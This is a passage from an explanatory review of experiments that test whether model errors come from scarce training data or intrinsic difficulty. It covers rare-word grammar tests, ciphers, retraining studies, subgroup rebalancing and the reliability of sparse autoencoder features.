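| Whether a verb can do without an object | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Whether a reflexive pronoun matches a noun's gender | 97.9% | 89.4% |
| Whether "this" or "these" fits a regular noun | 93.9% | 93.3% |
| Whether a verb agrees with its subject across a relative clause | 82.3% | 87.3% |

The losses are concentrated where the answer depends on how a particular word is used. To reject "Splicers weren't flounced", a model must have learned that "flounce" doesn't normally take an object, because nothing else in the sentence reveals it. Choosing between "this" and "these" only requires detecting whether the noun has a plural ending, which works even for a noun the model has hardly ever processed.

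Accuracy on some contrasts even rose with rare words. White and Arase suggest that common words can mislead a model in ways that rare words don't. In a sentence about a lieutenant "who had shoved most sergeants", the right verb is "has", but "sergeants have" is a familiar sequence. The equivalent sequence with very rare words, "zombis have", is less likely to mislead the model.

This pattern favours a narrower form of the coverage explanation. Rarity did most harm where the answer required the scarce knowledge, whereas a general effect of strangeness should have harmed all the contrasts, including those about plural endings. By the same logic, a rare feature that responds to something irrelevant to the task should seldom accompany an error. The small average loss is a poor measure of the effect's size, because it depends on how many of BLiMP's contrasts require knowledge of particular words.

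The size of the drop also depends on the scoring method. On verbs that can be used without an object, accuracy fell by 14.4 points when the models answered yes or no, but by only 1.6 points when the researchers compared sentence probabilities. Accuracy under the second method started about 20 points lower, so it had less room to fall.

*Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) gives a different kind of evidence that knowledge was missing. The researchers let a language model retrieve stored examples while it judged grammatical contrasts. Retrieval raised the odds of a right answer by roughly 60% on contrasts with low-frequency words, but had no detectable effect on contrasts with high-frequency words. As with the examples added for toxicity detection, the errors that disappeared can't have come from ambiguity in the test sentences.

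### Do very rare words make a sentence harder?

White and Arase kept the grammatical contrast the same, but very rare words may still have made the pairs harder to judge. They checked several ways this could have happened.

Models split unfamiliar words into more pieces, so sentences with very rare words averaged 14.0 tokens, compared with 9.7 for sentences with common words. The researchers therefore compared only pairs of nearly equal token length, which left about a third of the data. The average loss was 2.4 points in these pairs, up from 1.5 across all pairs, so length doesn't explain the loss.

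Sentences with very rare words also contain more unusual word combinations. The researchers extracted word pairs from the sentences and found that 18% of those from the common-word sentences never occurred in a large collection of American English, compared with 86% of those from the very rare ones. Among sentences that tested the same contrast with words from the same frequency band, the quarter with the most familiar combinations scored 78.0% and the quarter with the least familiar scored 75.8%. Unusual combinations therefore lower scores by about 2 points, far less than the losses of 15 points or more on individual contrasts.

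In the most informative check, three native speakers judged 720 sentence pairs from 12 contrasts, including eight chosen because the models had got worse on them. The speakers could choose a sentence or say they couldn't decide. The results on the eight declining contrasts were as follows.

| Measure | Common words | Rare words | Very rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: right, when they decided | 97.7% | 91.5% | 87.7% |
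| People: could not decide | 15.6% | 21.4% | 32.5% |
| Models: accuracy on the same pairs | 90.0% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Models: accuracy on pairs that at least two people got right | 92.6% | 88.3% | 88.4% |

So people had trouble with the same contrasts as the models. On three contrasts where the models had held steady, people were right about 98% of the time in every band, although they found the sentences at least as unnatural. When White and Arase kept only pairs that at least two people had judged correctly, the models' loss on the declining contrasts shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points. They concluded that ambiguity in the test sentences explains only part of the loss.

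Both of the errors described above could affect the 4.2-point figure. Three people are a rough measure of ambiguity, so some ambiguous pairs will have stayed in and kept the gap too large. But with very rare words, 54% of the "can't decide" answers came from people who did not know some of the words. As with the labellers who don't know a nightjar, such a pair may contain a rare word without being ambiguous, and removing it then removes part of the effect of scarcity. "Every opa isn't slicing himself", for example, is clear to anyone who knows that an opa is a grandfather. People with a dictionary at hand would judge these pairs better. The researchers also drew different sentences for each frequency band instead of swapping words within the same sentence, so they use the human judgments to check the quality of the pairs and not to estimate how much rarity hurts people.

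Word rarity is also only a proxy for feature rarity. White and Arase took word frequencies from a general collection of English, not from each model's training data, and did not examine internal features. A very rare noun can activate mostly common features, such as those for people, plurals or sentence subjects, while a sentence of common words can activate a rare feature if it mentions an unusual topic. FreqBLiMP shows that rarity in the input can cause errors when the grammatical task stays the same, but it doesn't show that rare features are active when those errors occur. Running an SAE on the same sentences could test this.

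### Ciphers that differ only in how common they are

An older experiment matched difficulty more closely. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "How" into "Ipx". The same procedure decodes all 25 possible shifts. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) explain in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* that shift ciphers separate how complex a task is from how common it is. Larger shifts take more counting, but the most common shifts online are 1 and 3, which tutorials use, and 13, which internet forums use to hide spoilers.

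*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on decoding 100 ordinary sentences at every shift of the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 82% of them at a shift of 1 and 76% at a shift of 3, but only 2% at a shift of 2. It decoded at least half at a shift of 13 and less than 3% at each remaining shift. A shift of 2 can hardly be more difficult in itself than both 1 and 3, so complexity can't plausibly explain these results. Frequency doesn't fully explain them either. In the web text that the researchers searched, 13 was by far the most common shift, yet GPT-4 did better on 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents.

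The other matched tasks gave the same result. GPT-4 formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time and from the second letters 3% of the time. It sorted words alphabetically with 80% accuracy and in reverse with 32%. Reverse order might be harder, so the researchers also tested numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common in text. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending. Reversing an order is therefore not hard in general, and GPT-4 probably had trouble with words because people rarely write about sorting them in reverse.

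These results are out of date. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason step by step before answering. The gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested 25 seven-letter words at each of the 25 shifts. When simply told to think step by step, Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44.2% of the words, GPT-4o 79.5%, and o3-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, 98.4% at its highest effort setting. A model that could handle only shifts of 1, 3 and 13 would have scored at most 12%. Decoding one word is easier than decoding a sentence, but o3-mini clearly did not depend on having seen a particular shift often.

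Some of the gap remained in o1. It used far more tokens for the rare cipher and the rare kind of acronym than for the common ones, even where its accuracy was the same. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also did better on a shift of 13 than on a shift of 12 when the hidden sentences were improbable. A model near 100% accuracy makes too few errors for rarity to have a visible effect. A comparison at equal difficulty should therefore include at least one level of difficulty, and ideally several, at which the model fails fairly often.

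Ciphers also show that the effects of scarcity can be overcome. More examples of the rare case are one possible fix, but models probably learned to decode a shift of 2 by getting better at carrying out a procedure one letter at a time. There is no sign that people began to publish more messages with that shift. GPT-4's errors still count as effects of scarcity here, because it could handle the common versions of the same task.

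### Making the same question harder or easier

Researchers can also do the reverse, keeping a question's subject the same and changing its difficulty. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, did this with school mathematics problems from GSM8K and a set of logic puzzles. They scored each question's difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models. They then had another model compare easy and hard questions and propose reasons for the difference, such as having to keep track of four or more separate things.

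To test these reasons, the researchers had a model edit questions to change one property while keeping everything else the same as far as possible. One problem asks how far the last of four dogs needs to walk, given the average and the distances for the other three. The easier version has three dogs. A harder version of a shopping problem adds shirts to a list of shorts, trousers and shoes. Two more models independently solved each edited question and checked that only the intended property had changed. The researchers then tested 17 open models on mathematics and 16 on logic, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

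| Edit | Number of edits | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, harder | 141 | 45.0% | 29.8% | −15.3 |
| Mathematics, easier | 51 | 25.6% | 57.8% | +32.2 |
| Logic, harder | 67 | 60.6% | 36.8% | −23.9 |
| Logic, easier | 55 | 36.8% | 65.3% | +28.5 |

The "before" scores come from older test runs by other researchers, which may have used different settings. A general difference between the runs would have moved all four scores in the same direction, so it could not explain the results. Memorisation is a more serious worry because GSM8K has been public for years, and a model that has memorised an original question will do worse on any edited version, however easy. This may have exaggerated the effect of the harder edits, but it would have reduced the effect of the easier ones. Edits that change a question's names and numbers without changing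 its difficulty would show how much memorisation affects the scores.

These changes are much larger than the average losses in FreqBLiMP, but the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because nobody knows how many extra shirts are equivalent to a hundredfold drop in word frequency. The editing experiment does show that difficulty can cause many errors when the topic and most of the wording stay the same.

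It doesn't show that those errors would remain with more training examples, as they would if the problems were intrinsically difficult. Problems with four quantities may be rarer in training data than problems with three, so adding a quantity may also reduce coverage. Many of the tested models were small and several years old, and stronger models handle such problems easily. Most of the properties Cui and colleagues found are forms of complexity, which may not leave an error floor.

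One property on their list does fit the definition. Some GSM8K questions had a wrong reference answer, and these scored 3.7 points higher on the difficulty scale. A model with a 90% chance of being marked right on an ordinary question would have only about an 18% chance on one 3.7 points harder. The estimate is based on only two of the 200 test questions, but its direction is as expected.

Cui and colleagues did not record which internal features their edits activated, so their experiment tests only the link between difficulty and error. Running an SAE on each question before and after the edit would test whether difficulty also activates rare features. If the fourth dog activated rare features as well as causing mistakes, difficulty would have produced the correlation in questions about the same dogs. If the harder versions activated much the same features as the originals, the difficulty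 explanation would need another source of rare activations, perhaps damaged inputs such as questions with typos.

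## Whether changing the training data changes the errors

A comparison at equal difficulty depends on an accurate measure of difficulty. Retraining experiments avoid much of this problem by changing the training data and keeping the same test inputs. As in the toxicity experiments, the test inputs keep their ambiguities and wrong labels, so if a retrained network reliably makes fewer errors on them, the change in the training data must have caused the improvement.

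### What to hold fixed

Suppose a network misclassifies 40 of 100 test photographs of herons. A developer adds 500 heron photographs to the training data and retrains the network, which then misclassifies 28. The improvement may come simply from having a larger training set. To check, the developer trains another network on the original data plus 500 photographs of other things. If that network misclassifies 36 of the test photographs, only 8 of the 12 corrections depend on the added photographs showing herons.

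The developer also needs control items, which are test inputs whose training coverage stayed the same. If errors on owls and gulls fall as much as errors on herons, the network has improved in general. Two networks trained on the same data seldom make exactly the same errors, so the developer has to train each version several times and compare the averages.

### Removing documents from the whole corpus

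Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, ran an early experiment of this kind on trivia questions. They counted a document as relevant to a question if it mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" Models were right more often on questions with more relevant documents in their training data. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of questions right with about ten relevant documents and more than 55% with about 10,000.

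Questions about obscure subjects might also be harder in themselves. To check this, the researchers used another set of questions, each answered by five people, and compared one person's answer with the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, but they had the necessary Wikipedia text in front of them, and articles on obscure subjects are shorter. The check shows that the rare questions have clear answers, which counts against ambiguity as the cause of the errors, but it measures reading rather than recall.

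Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. They grouped questions by their number of relevant documents and sampled 100 from each group. They then deleted every document relevant to the sampled questions, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that originally had few, because the first model already got most of those wrong.

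The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. The researchers tried to allow for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but a general decline would lower accuracy on those questions too. To isolate the effect of the deletions, they would have needed to subtract the change in accuracy on questions whose documents stayed in. Still, a slight general decline is unlikely to explain the large drops.

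### Rewriting a short stretch of training

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) designed a cheaper, better-controlled experiment. They used the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, a language model whose developers have published its training data and many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Researchers can therefore return to a checkpoint and repeat the next part of training with different documents.

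They first select test items on which the model's behaviour changes during a certain stretch of training. They then find the documents in that stretch that seem relevant to those items. Finally, they replace those documents and retrain from the checkpoint before the stretch, keeping the other documents in their original order.

The main experiment used simple facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. A fact counted as learned at the first checkpoint where the model picked the right answer from a list, if it kept doing so at later checkpoints. The researchers repeated 500 training steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one. To prevent learning, they replaced documents that mention both parts of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the data in those steps. In a more drastic version, they replaced every document that mentions either part,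 which made up 17% to 44% of the data. More than 96% of the replacements had the same number of tokens as the originals, so the amount of training stayed the same.

Replacing the documents that mention both parts lowered accuracy on the selected facts, but accuracy remained 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer. Replacing every mention of either part stopped the learning completely. Accuracy on all other facts hardly changed, so the altered data had not damaged the model in general. However, this control group is imperfect because it includes facts the model had not yet learned and so could not lose.

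If a model can learn that Paris is the capital of France with no document in the stretch mentioning both, counting such documents doesn't fully measure training coverage. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the model may have relied on earlier documents or connected several documents that each held part of the fact. The drastic version doesn't show which is right, because it removes nearly everything about France along with the documents that matter.

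The researchers then used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and from OpenBookQA and SciQ, which cover science. These questions often have no pair of names to search for, so the researchers ranked documents by the keywords the documents shared with the question and its answer. They replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents for each question. They also tried the reverse for questions the model had learned one checkpoint later, moving the matching documents from the later stretch to the earlier one. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs.

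| Model and test | Learned questions, original data | Same questions, documents removed | Questions learned later, original data | Same questions, documents inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 21.3% | 29.1% |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 20.4% | 47.1% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 14.9% | 34.5% |
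| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 11.9% | 59.4% |

The columns for the original data show why repeated runs are necessary. The researchers chose the learned questions because the original model had answered all of them correctly. When they repeated the same stretch of training with the same documents, the model got 10% to 22% of those questions wrong, and it got 12% to 21% of the later questions right without any new documents. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute this to small differences in how the computation runs when it is spread over many processors. If they had compared the altered runs only with the original model, they would have also attributed these changes to the altered documents.

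The researchers also chose documents a second way, which works as a rough control for relevance. A neural network converted each question and document into a list of numbers, and the researchers picked the documents whose numbers were closest to the question's. They again replaced 1,000 documents per question, and accuracy fell by 4 to 30 points, compared with 13 to 42 for the keyword method. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, rated a sample of the documents and marked fewer of the neural network's choices as relevant. Replacing more relevant documents therefore did more harm, as the coverage explanation predicts.

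The same study also edited training documents instead of replacing them. The researchers used pairs of sentences that mention two professions and differ only in the gender of a pronoun, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and the same sentence with "he." They selected pairs where the model correctly identified whom the pronoun referred to only when its gender matched the stereotype for the profession. They then switched the gender of pronouns in training documents that mention those professions. The gap in accuracy between the stereotyped and the other sentences narrowed in both models. Because two sentences that differ in one pronoun are about equally difficult, this is good evidence that the balance of the training data had caused the gap. However, the gap could have narrowed partly because accuracy fell on the stereotyped sentences.

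### How long the effect lasts

Nadkarni and colleagues tested their models immediately after the altered stretch, so their results don't show how much of the effect would remain at the end of training. An experiment on a single passage suggests that effects can fade. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch, using the same eight random starting points under each of four conditions. In three conditions they inserted a 194-token passage once, at step 200 of 9,536, and in the fourth they inserted nothing. Models with the same starting point had identical weights until step 200.

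Two of the passages were fluent prose, one about a real musician and one about an invented one. Fifty steps after training on one of them, models from all eight starting points assigned its tokens about 4% higher probability than models that had trained on the other. By the end of training, the researchers could no longer detect a difference for either passage. They would probably have detected one for the invented musician if most of the effect had remained, but the test for the real musician was too imprecise to detect even an effect of the original size.

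If what a network learns fades, poor training coverage could cause errors in a second way. The network receives few updates from a rare kind of example, and it may also lose what it learned from one before the next appears. Coverage would then depend on the spacing of examples as well as their number. But one passage inserted early in a small model's training is little evidence for this, and a model may retain a passage longer if it recurs or comes late in training.

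### Items that the model could learn

Removing documents makes a well-covered item scarce, so the experiments of Kandpal and Nadkarni show that scarcity can make a model fail on something it would otherwise have learned. But the researchers chose items the model could learn, which excludes items too ambiguous for any amount of data to help. An item that was rare from the start may be scarce, ambiguous or both, and removing its few documents would not show which. Kandpal's rare questions, for example, are uninformative because the model already failed on most of them and removal could hardly lower its accuracy.

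Inserting documents into the training data could test whether the errors change, but Nadkarni and colleagues inserted them for facts and questions that the model was going to learn by the next checkpoint anyway, and took them from the training data just before that checkpoint. The results show that a model learns something sooner if it sees the relevant documents sooner. They don't show that more documents would fix the errors that remain at the end of training. The fine-tuning experiments with Feature Activation Coverage came closer to testing that, but the added examples were relevant to the task as well as rare.

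### Rebalancing naturally occurring groups

Fairness research offers some evidence on naturally occurring failures because it studies why models make more errors on some groups of people or images. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) examined groups in chest X-rays, pictures of skin lesions and online comments. They trained each model on a random part of the data, then fine-tuned it on 11 datasets of equal size, in which one group's share of the examples ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They averaged the results over nine runs.

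Including examples from a group in the fine-tuning data made a model more accurate on some groups but not others. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if none of its fine-tuning images came from that source. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. X-rays showing support devices made up less than a fifth of the initial training data, yet the model did not improve on them when the researchers fine-tuned it on more. Some of the groups with the worst initial results hardly improved either.

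These results count against the assumption that any under-represented group will benefit from more data. They are weaker evidence against the coverage explanation, because a fifth of a large X-ray collection can still be thousands of images. The initial training had also included every group, so even a group that made up 0% of the fine-tuning data had some training coverage.

Alloula and colleagues found a better predictor in the networks' internal activations. They measured how differently a network represents two groups by the total variation distance, which is 0 if the groups' activations have the same distribution and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. They made this comparison between inputs with the same right answer. Suppose that the distance is at most ε, that the right answers are equally common in both groups, and that two final layers use the same activations but come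 from different fine-tuning data. If their overall accuracies are A′ and A″, and their accuracies on group g are A′(g) and A″(g), then

|A′(g) − A″(g)| ≤ 2ε + |A′ − A″|.

If ε = 0.01 and the overall accuracies differ by half a percentage point, accuracy on the group can change by at most 2.5 points, whatever the group's share of the fine-tuning data.

In one experiment, a network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. Red and green digits produced similar activations, and accuracy on each colour hardly depended on its share of the training data. The activations for low and high digits were about twice as far apart as those for red and green digits, and accuracy on each of these groups dropped sharply as its share fell. The groups were equally large in the initial training data and the network was equally accurate on them, so neither scarcity nor difficulty explains why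 the share mattered so much more for low and high digits.

In the larger datasets too, the more differently a network represented a group from the others, the more that group depended on having its own training examples. This narrows the coverage explanation, because a network can apply what it learned from common groups to a rare group that activates much the same features. It probably needs examples of a rare group whose features are distinctive. However, Alloula and colleagues measured the distance between groups over all activations in a late layer, and did not test whether rare features in particular accounted for that distance.

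### Gaps that rebalancing does not close

Chest X-rays also provide a case where raising a group's share of the training data did not remove the errors. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, trained networks to diagnose diseases, using training sets with 0%, 50% or 100% women. For each of ten random splits of the data, they tested all three versions on the same images, half of them from women. The proportion of women in training affected the results, strongly for some diseases. But on the NIH collection of X-rays, the networks diagnosed collapsed lungs better in men even when all the training images came from women, so a shortage of women relative to men can't explain the difference.

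Breast tissue might have caused the gap by hiding part of the lungs and making women's X-rays harder to read. But the gap remained when the researchers cropped out the lower two fifths of every image. It was also reversed in another collection, CheXpert, and a physical difference between men and women would not explain that reversal. When the researchers trained networks on each collection and tested them on both, the large gap appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever collection the network had trained on. The cause therefore seems to be in the NIH test set rather than in the training data.

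Wrong labels are one possible explanation for the gap. Software extracted the labels from written reports, and it could label "no change from previous" as "no finding" even if the previous X-ray showed a disease. Many patients had several X-rays. When Weng and colleagues kept one per patient, accuracy was consistently higher if they preferred X-rays labelled as diseased than if they picked one at random. They took this as a sign that many "no finding" labels are wrong, especially in the NIH dataset. They did not show that wrong labels are more common for women, so the gap remains unexplained.

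Additional data can also fail to help because they differ from the data the model will be used on. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on records of 1,000 intensive-care patients from one hospital, then added records of 1,000 patients from another hospital or, as a control, 1,000 more from the same one. Adding data from the same hospital usually improved accuracy but sometimes lowered it for a minority group. Across hospitals, raising an ethnic group's share of the training data did not reliably improve predictions for that group. These tests were noisy because each used only 400 patients. A group that makes up 5% of them has 20 patients, so one additional error lowers its accuracy by 5 percentage points.

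### Adding data like the failures

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) includes a small experiment that starts from errors a network makes and compares adding targeted data with adding the same amount of random data. The researchers wrote a program that searches for sets of similar inputs on which a network does badly. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a network trained to recognise blond hair often failed on blond men. In CheXpert, a network trained to tell ill patients from healthy ones often failed on ill patients X-rayed from the front and healthy ones X-rayed from the side.

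The researchers added either images of these kinds or the same number of random images from the same source to the training data, and retrained each version three times. The table gives accuracy for the worst-performing group.

| Training data | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| With random images added | 42.4% | 50.0% |
| With images like the failures added | 59.8% | 70.1% |

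Adding random images produced about a fifth of the improvement in CelebA and a third in CheXpert. The rest came from adding images of the right kind. More training examples removed many of the original errors, so those errors were not due to intrinsic difficulty.

Scarcity may still not be the whole reason. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so a network can learn to treat a feminine face as a sign of blond hair. Adding photographs of blond men supplies more of a scarce kind of image, but it also makes that shortcut less reliable. Frontal images make up about 85% of CheXpert, so that view was not scarce. The additions there may have helped mainly by changing how often each view appeared with each label.

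### Planting rare and mislabelled groups

The cause of an error is less doubtful when researchers create it themselves. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) did this on a large scale in *Domino* to test programs that search for groups of errors. They altered collections of photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity in one of three ways. They created rare groups by cutting one kind of example to between 1% and 10% of its class, noisy groups by mislabelling 1% to 30% of one kind of example, and misleading correlations, such as one between a collapsed lung and the tube that doctors use to treat it.

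The benchmark includes a trained network only if it was at least 10 percentage points less accurate on the planted group than on other inputs. It contains many cases where scarcity produced errors, but it can't show how often scarcity does so, because the researchers left out the cases where it didn't. When Yu and colleagues later checked the 886 publicly available cases, they found that the networks did better than average on a number of the planted groups. Many cases contain more than one planted group, and a network need not fail on all of them. Making a kind of image rare, or mislabelling some of it, evidently doesn't always cause errors on it.

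Yu and colleagues compared four search programs on these cases. The two most accurate found rare and noisy groups about equally easily. Of the ten inputs that their own program ranked highest, 61.1% belonged to the planted group when it was rare and 60.6% when it was noisy. The two weaker programs found noisy groups more easily than rare ones. So when one of the better programs finds a coherent cluster of errors, it is hard to tell from that alone whether scarce examples or wrong labels produced it.

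Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, repeated the approach on chest X-rays. For the rare group, they reduced side views to 2% of the training images that showed an enlarged heart. For the noisy group, they reversed the labels of 30% of the frontal training images that showed any abnormality. They trained 100 networks for each cause, each on 1,000 images, and again required a 10-point drop in accuracy. They then tried seven versions of a search program, which differed in their use of the images, the doctors' reports and other records.

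For the rare group, all seven versions beat the baseline of treating all the errors as one group, but for the noisy group only three did. The researchers explain that the wrong labels increased errors on normal X-rays as well as on abnormal ones, so many of the errors lay outside the group they had mislabelled. This makes it harder to trace an error to its cause through the features active on the failed input. If wrong labels on one kind of training image cause errors on another kind, those features may have little to do with the mislabelled images.

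Neither benchmark had a kind of test image that was deliberately blurred or made ambiguous, which would match the difficulty explanation most closely. The planted groups show that scarce training data and wrong training labels can each cause clustered errors, but not how either compares with missing information in the input as a cause.

### Giving uncertain examples more training

Retraining can also help to distinguish atypical training examples from mislabelled ones. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network responds differently to the two kinds when it trains more on them. They used augmentation, a standard technique that creates new versions of a training image by flipping or slightly cropping it. Extra versions of an unusual but correctly labelled horse should help the network learn to recognise it. If the horse is labelled "donkey",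 the label still conflicts with what the network has learned from the other horses.

The researchers prepared training sets from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 60% of the images were typical, 20% were atypical and 20% had randomly shuffled labels. In one version, the atypical images were those that appeared once, while typical images appeared twice. In the other, the atypical images were those that had the lowest scores on an existing measure of consistency with the rest of the dataset. During training, the researchers ranked all the images by the probability that the network gave to the recorded label.

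Without augmentation, the atypical and mislabelled images had similar ranks and were indistinguishable by rank at the end of training. When the researchers augmented every image, the atypical ones rose in the ranking while most of the mislabelled ones stayed at the bottom, although the network began to memorise some wrong labels late in training. Augmenting only the 20% of images with the lowest probabilities after the first three passes through the data separated the two groups most clearly, and the separation lasted throughout training.

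The table gives the accuracy on test images for the version that varied how often images appeared.

| Augmentation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 36.7% |
| All images | 67.7% | 54.3% |
| Uncertain images only | 83.1% | 48.8% |

Augmenting only the uncertain images gave the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, so the method that best separates the two kinds of image does not always produce the most accurate network.

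This is a weaker test of scarcity than it seems. Even when an image appears once instead of twice, the dataset still contains many others from its class (thousands in CIFAR-10 and hundreds in CIFAR-100), so that kind of image isn't rare. The consistency score does pick out unusual images, but some may be ambiguous or may have been mislabeled before the experiment. Augmentation only adds altered copies of existing images, so it can't supply a view of a horse that the training set lacks.

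D'souza and colleagues also mislabelled only images from outside the atypical group, so they did not test whether augmentation helps with images that are both atypical and mislabelled. Maini and colleagues' forgetting times failed in that case.

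## Whether the rare feature is real and takes part in the error

Both explanations assume that a rare feature represents something rare in the input or training data. But a feature may be rare only because of how researchers trained the SAE that defines it. And even a feature that represents something real may play no part in the error it accompanies.

### Rarity that comes from the SAE

*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) describes an SAE with 16,384 features, trained on a single-layer language model. About 60% of the features were ultra-rare, firing on fewer than one token in 10,000. An SAE's encoder gives each feature a direction, and the feature fires when the model's activations point far enough along it. Nearly all the ultra-rare features had almost the same direction, with 97.5% having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with their average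 (1 means identical directions). On one input, 95% of them fired together. They therefore did not appear to represent thousands of separate rare properties.

That is about 9,300 features. If the model had failed on this input, a researcher could have reported thousands of rare features linked to the error, even though the activations were unusual in only one direction.

The author could not work out what the shared direction represents. A second SAE with different random starting weights learned the same direction, which suggests that it reflects something in the language model. A reader proposed instead that these features were dying. Training pushes a useless feature to fire as seldom as possible, but it updates the feature's weights only when the feature fires, so the process slows as the feature gets rarer. Useless features would all drift towards whichever direction fires least, and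 their firing frequency would depend mostly on when training stopped. However, the ultra-rare features began to fire more often late in training, which fits this explanation badly. Removing them lowered the SAE's score for preserving the model's predictions only from 92% to 91%.

SAEs can also miss features that really are rare. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features whose firing frequencies ranged from about 6% down to 0.0003%. The best of four SAE designs recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the more frequent ones. If the best design had recovered exactly the most frequent 43%, it would have missed every feature that fires on less than about 0.09% of inputs. If SAEs behave similarly on real models, the scarce property behind an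 error may have no feature of its own, and the rare feature that fires may represent something else.

A sensible-looking label is weak evidence that a feature is real. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models while holding some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. The resulting features scored 0.87 on a standard test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

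### Features that change from run to run

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of the same feature in the other SAE. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, two SAEs shared 42%, and about 35% of one SAE's features had no match in any of eight others.

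The features that fired least often were mostly unshared. But many unshared features fired more often than the shared ones, so low firing frequency doesn't reliably identify an unstable feature.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They compared stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, with unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and the stable ones on 0.44%. Unstable features more often responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. They also had much less influence on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for their lower activity. An unstable rare feature is therefore unlikely to contribute to an error.

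Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs lie in much the same region of activation space, which each SAE seems to divide up in its own way. The activity in that region may therefore be real and unusual rather than noise, even though the individual features and how often they fire depend on the run. A researcher who finds that rare features accompany errors should check whether the link holds in several SAEs.

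Smaller SAEs are more reproducible. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features matched between runs for an SAE with 512 features, but only 54.5% for one with 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained an SAE with 15 features five times and matched 93.3% of them on average. An SAE that small has little room for rare features, so the SAEs most likely to contain them are also the least reproducible.

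The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of a language model's activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one common design, with the number of features held fixed, 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched those learned from 500 million, as did 29% of those learned from 50 million. Reconstruction was nearly as good with 50 million tokens as with 500 million, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the features would stay the same with more training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting both reconstruction error and stability across runs.

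### Under-training that looked like superposition

The network being studied can also produce misleading features if it has not trained for long enough. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained small artificial networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, so every feature could have its own dimension. When each feature was present in only 1% of inputs, about 82% of the features still overlapped after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000.

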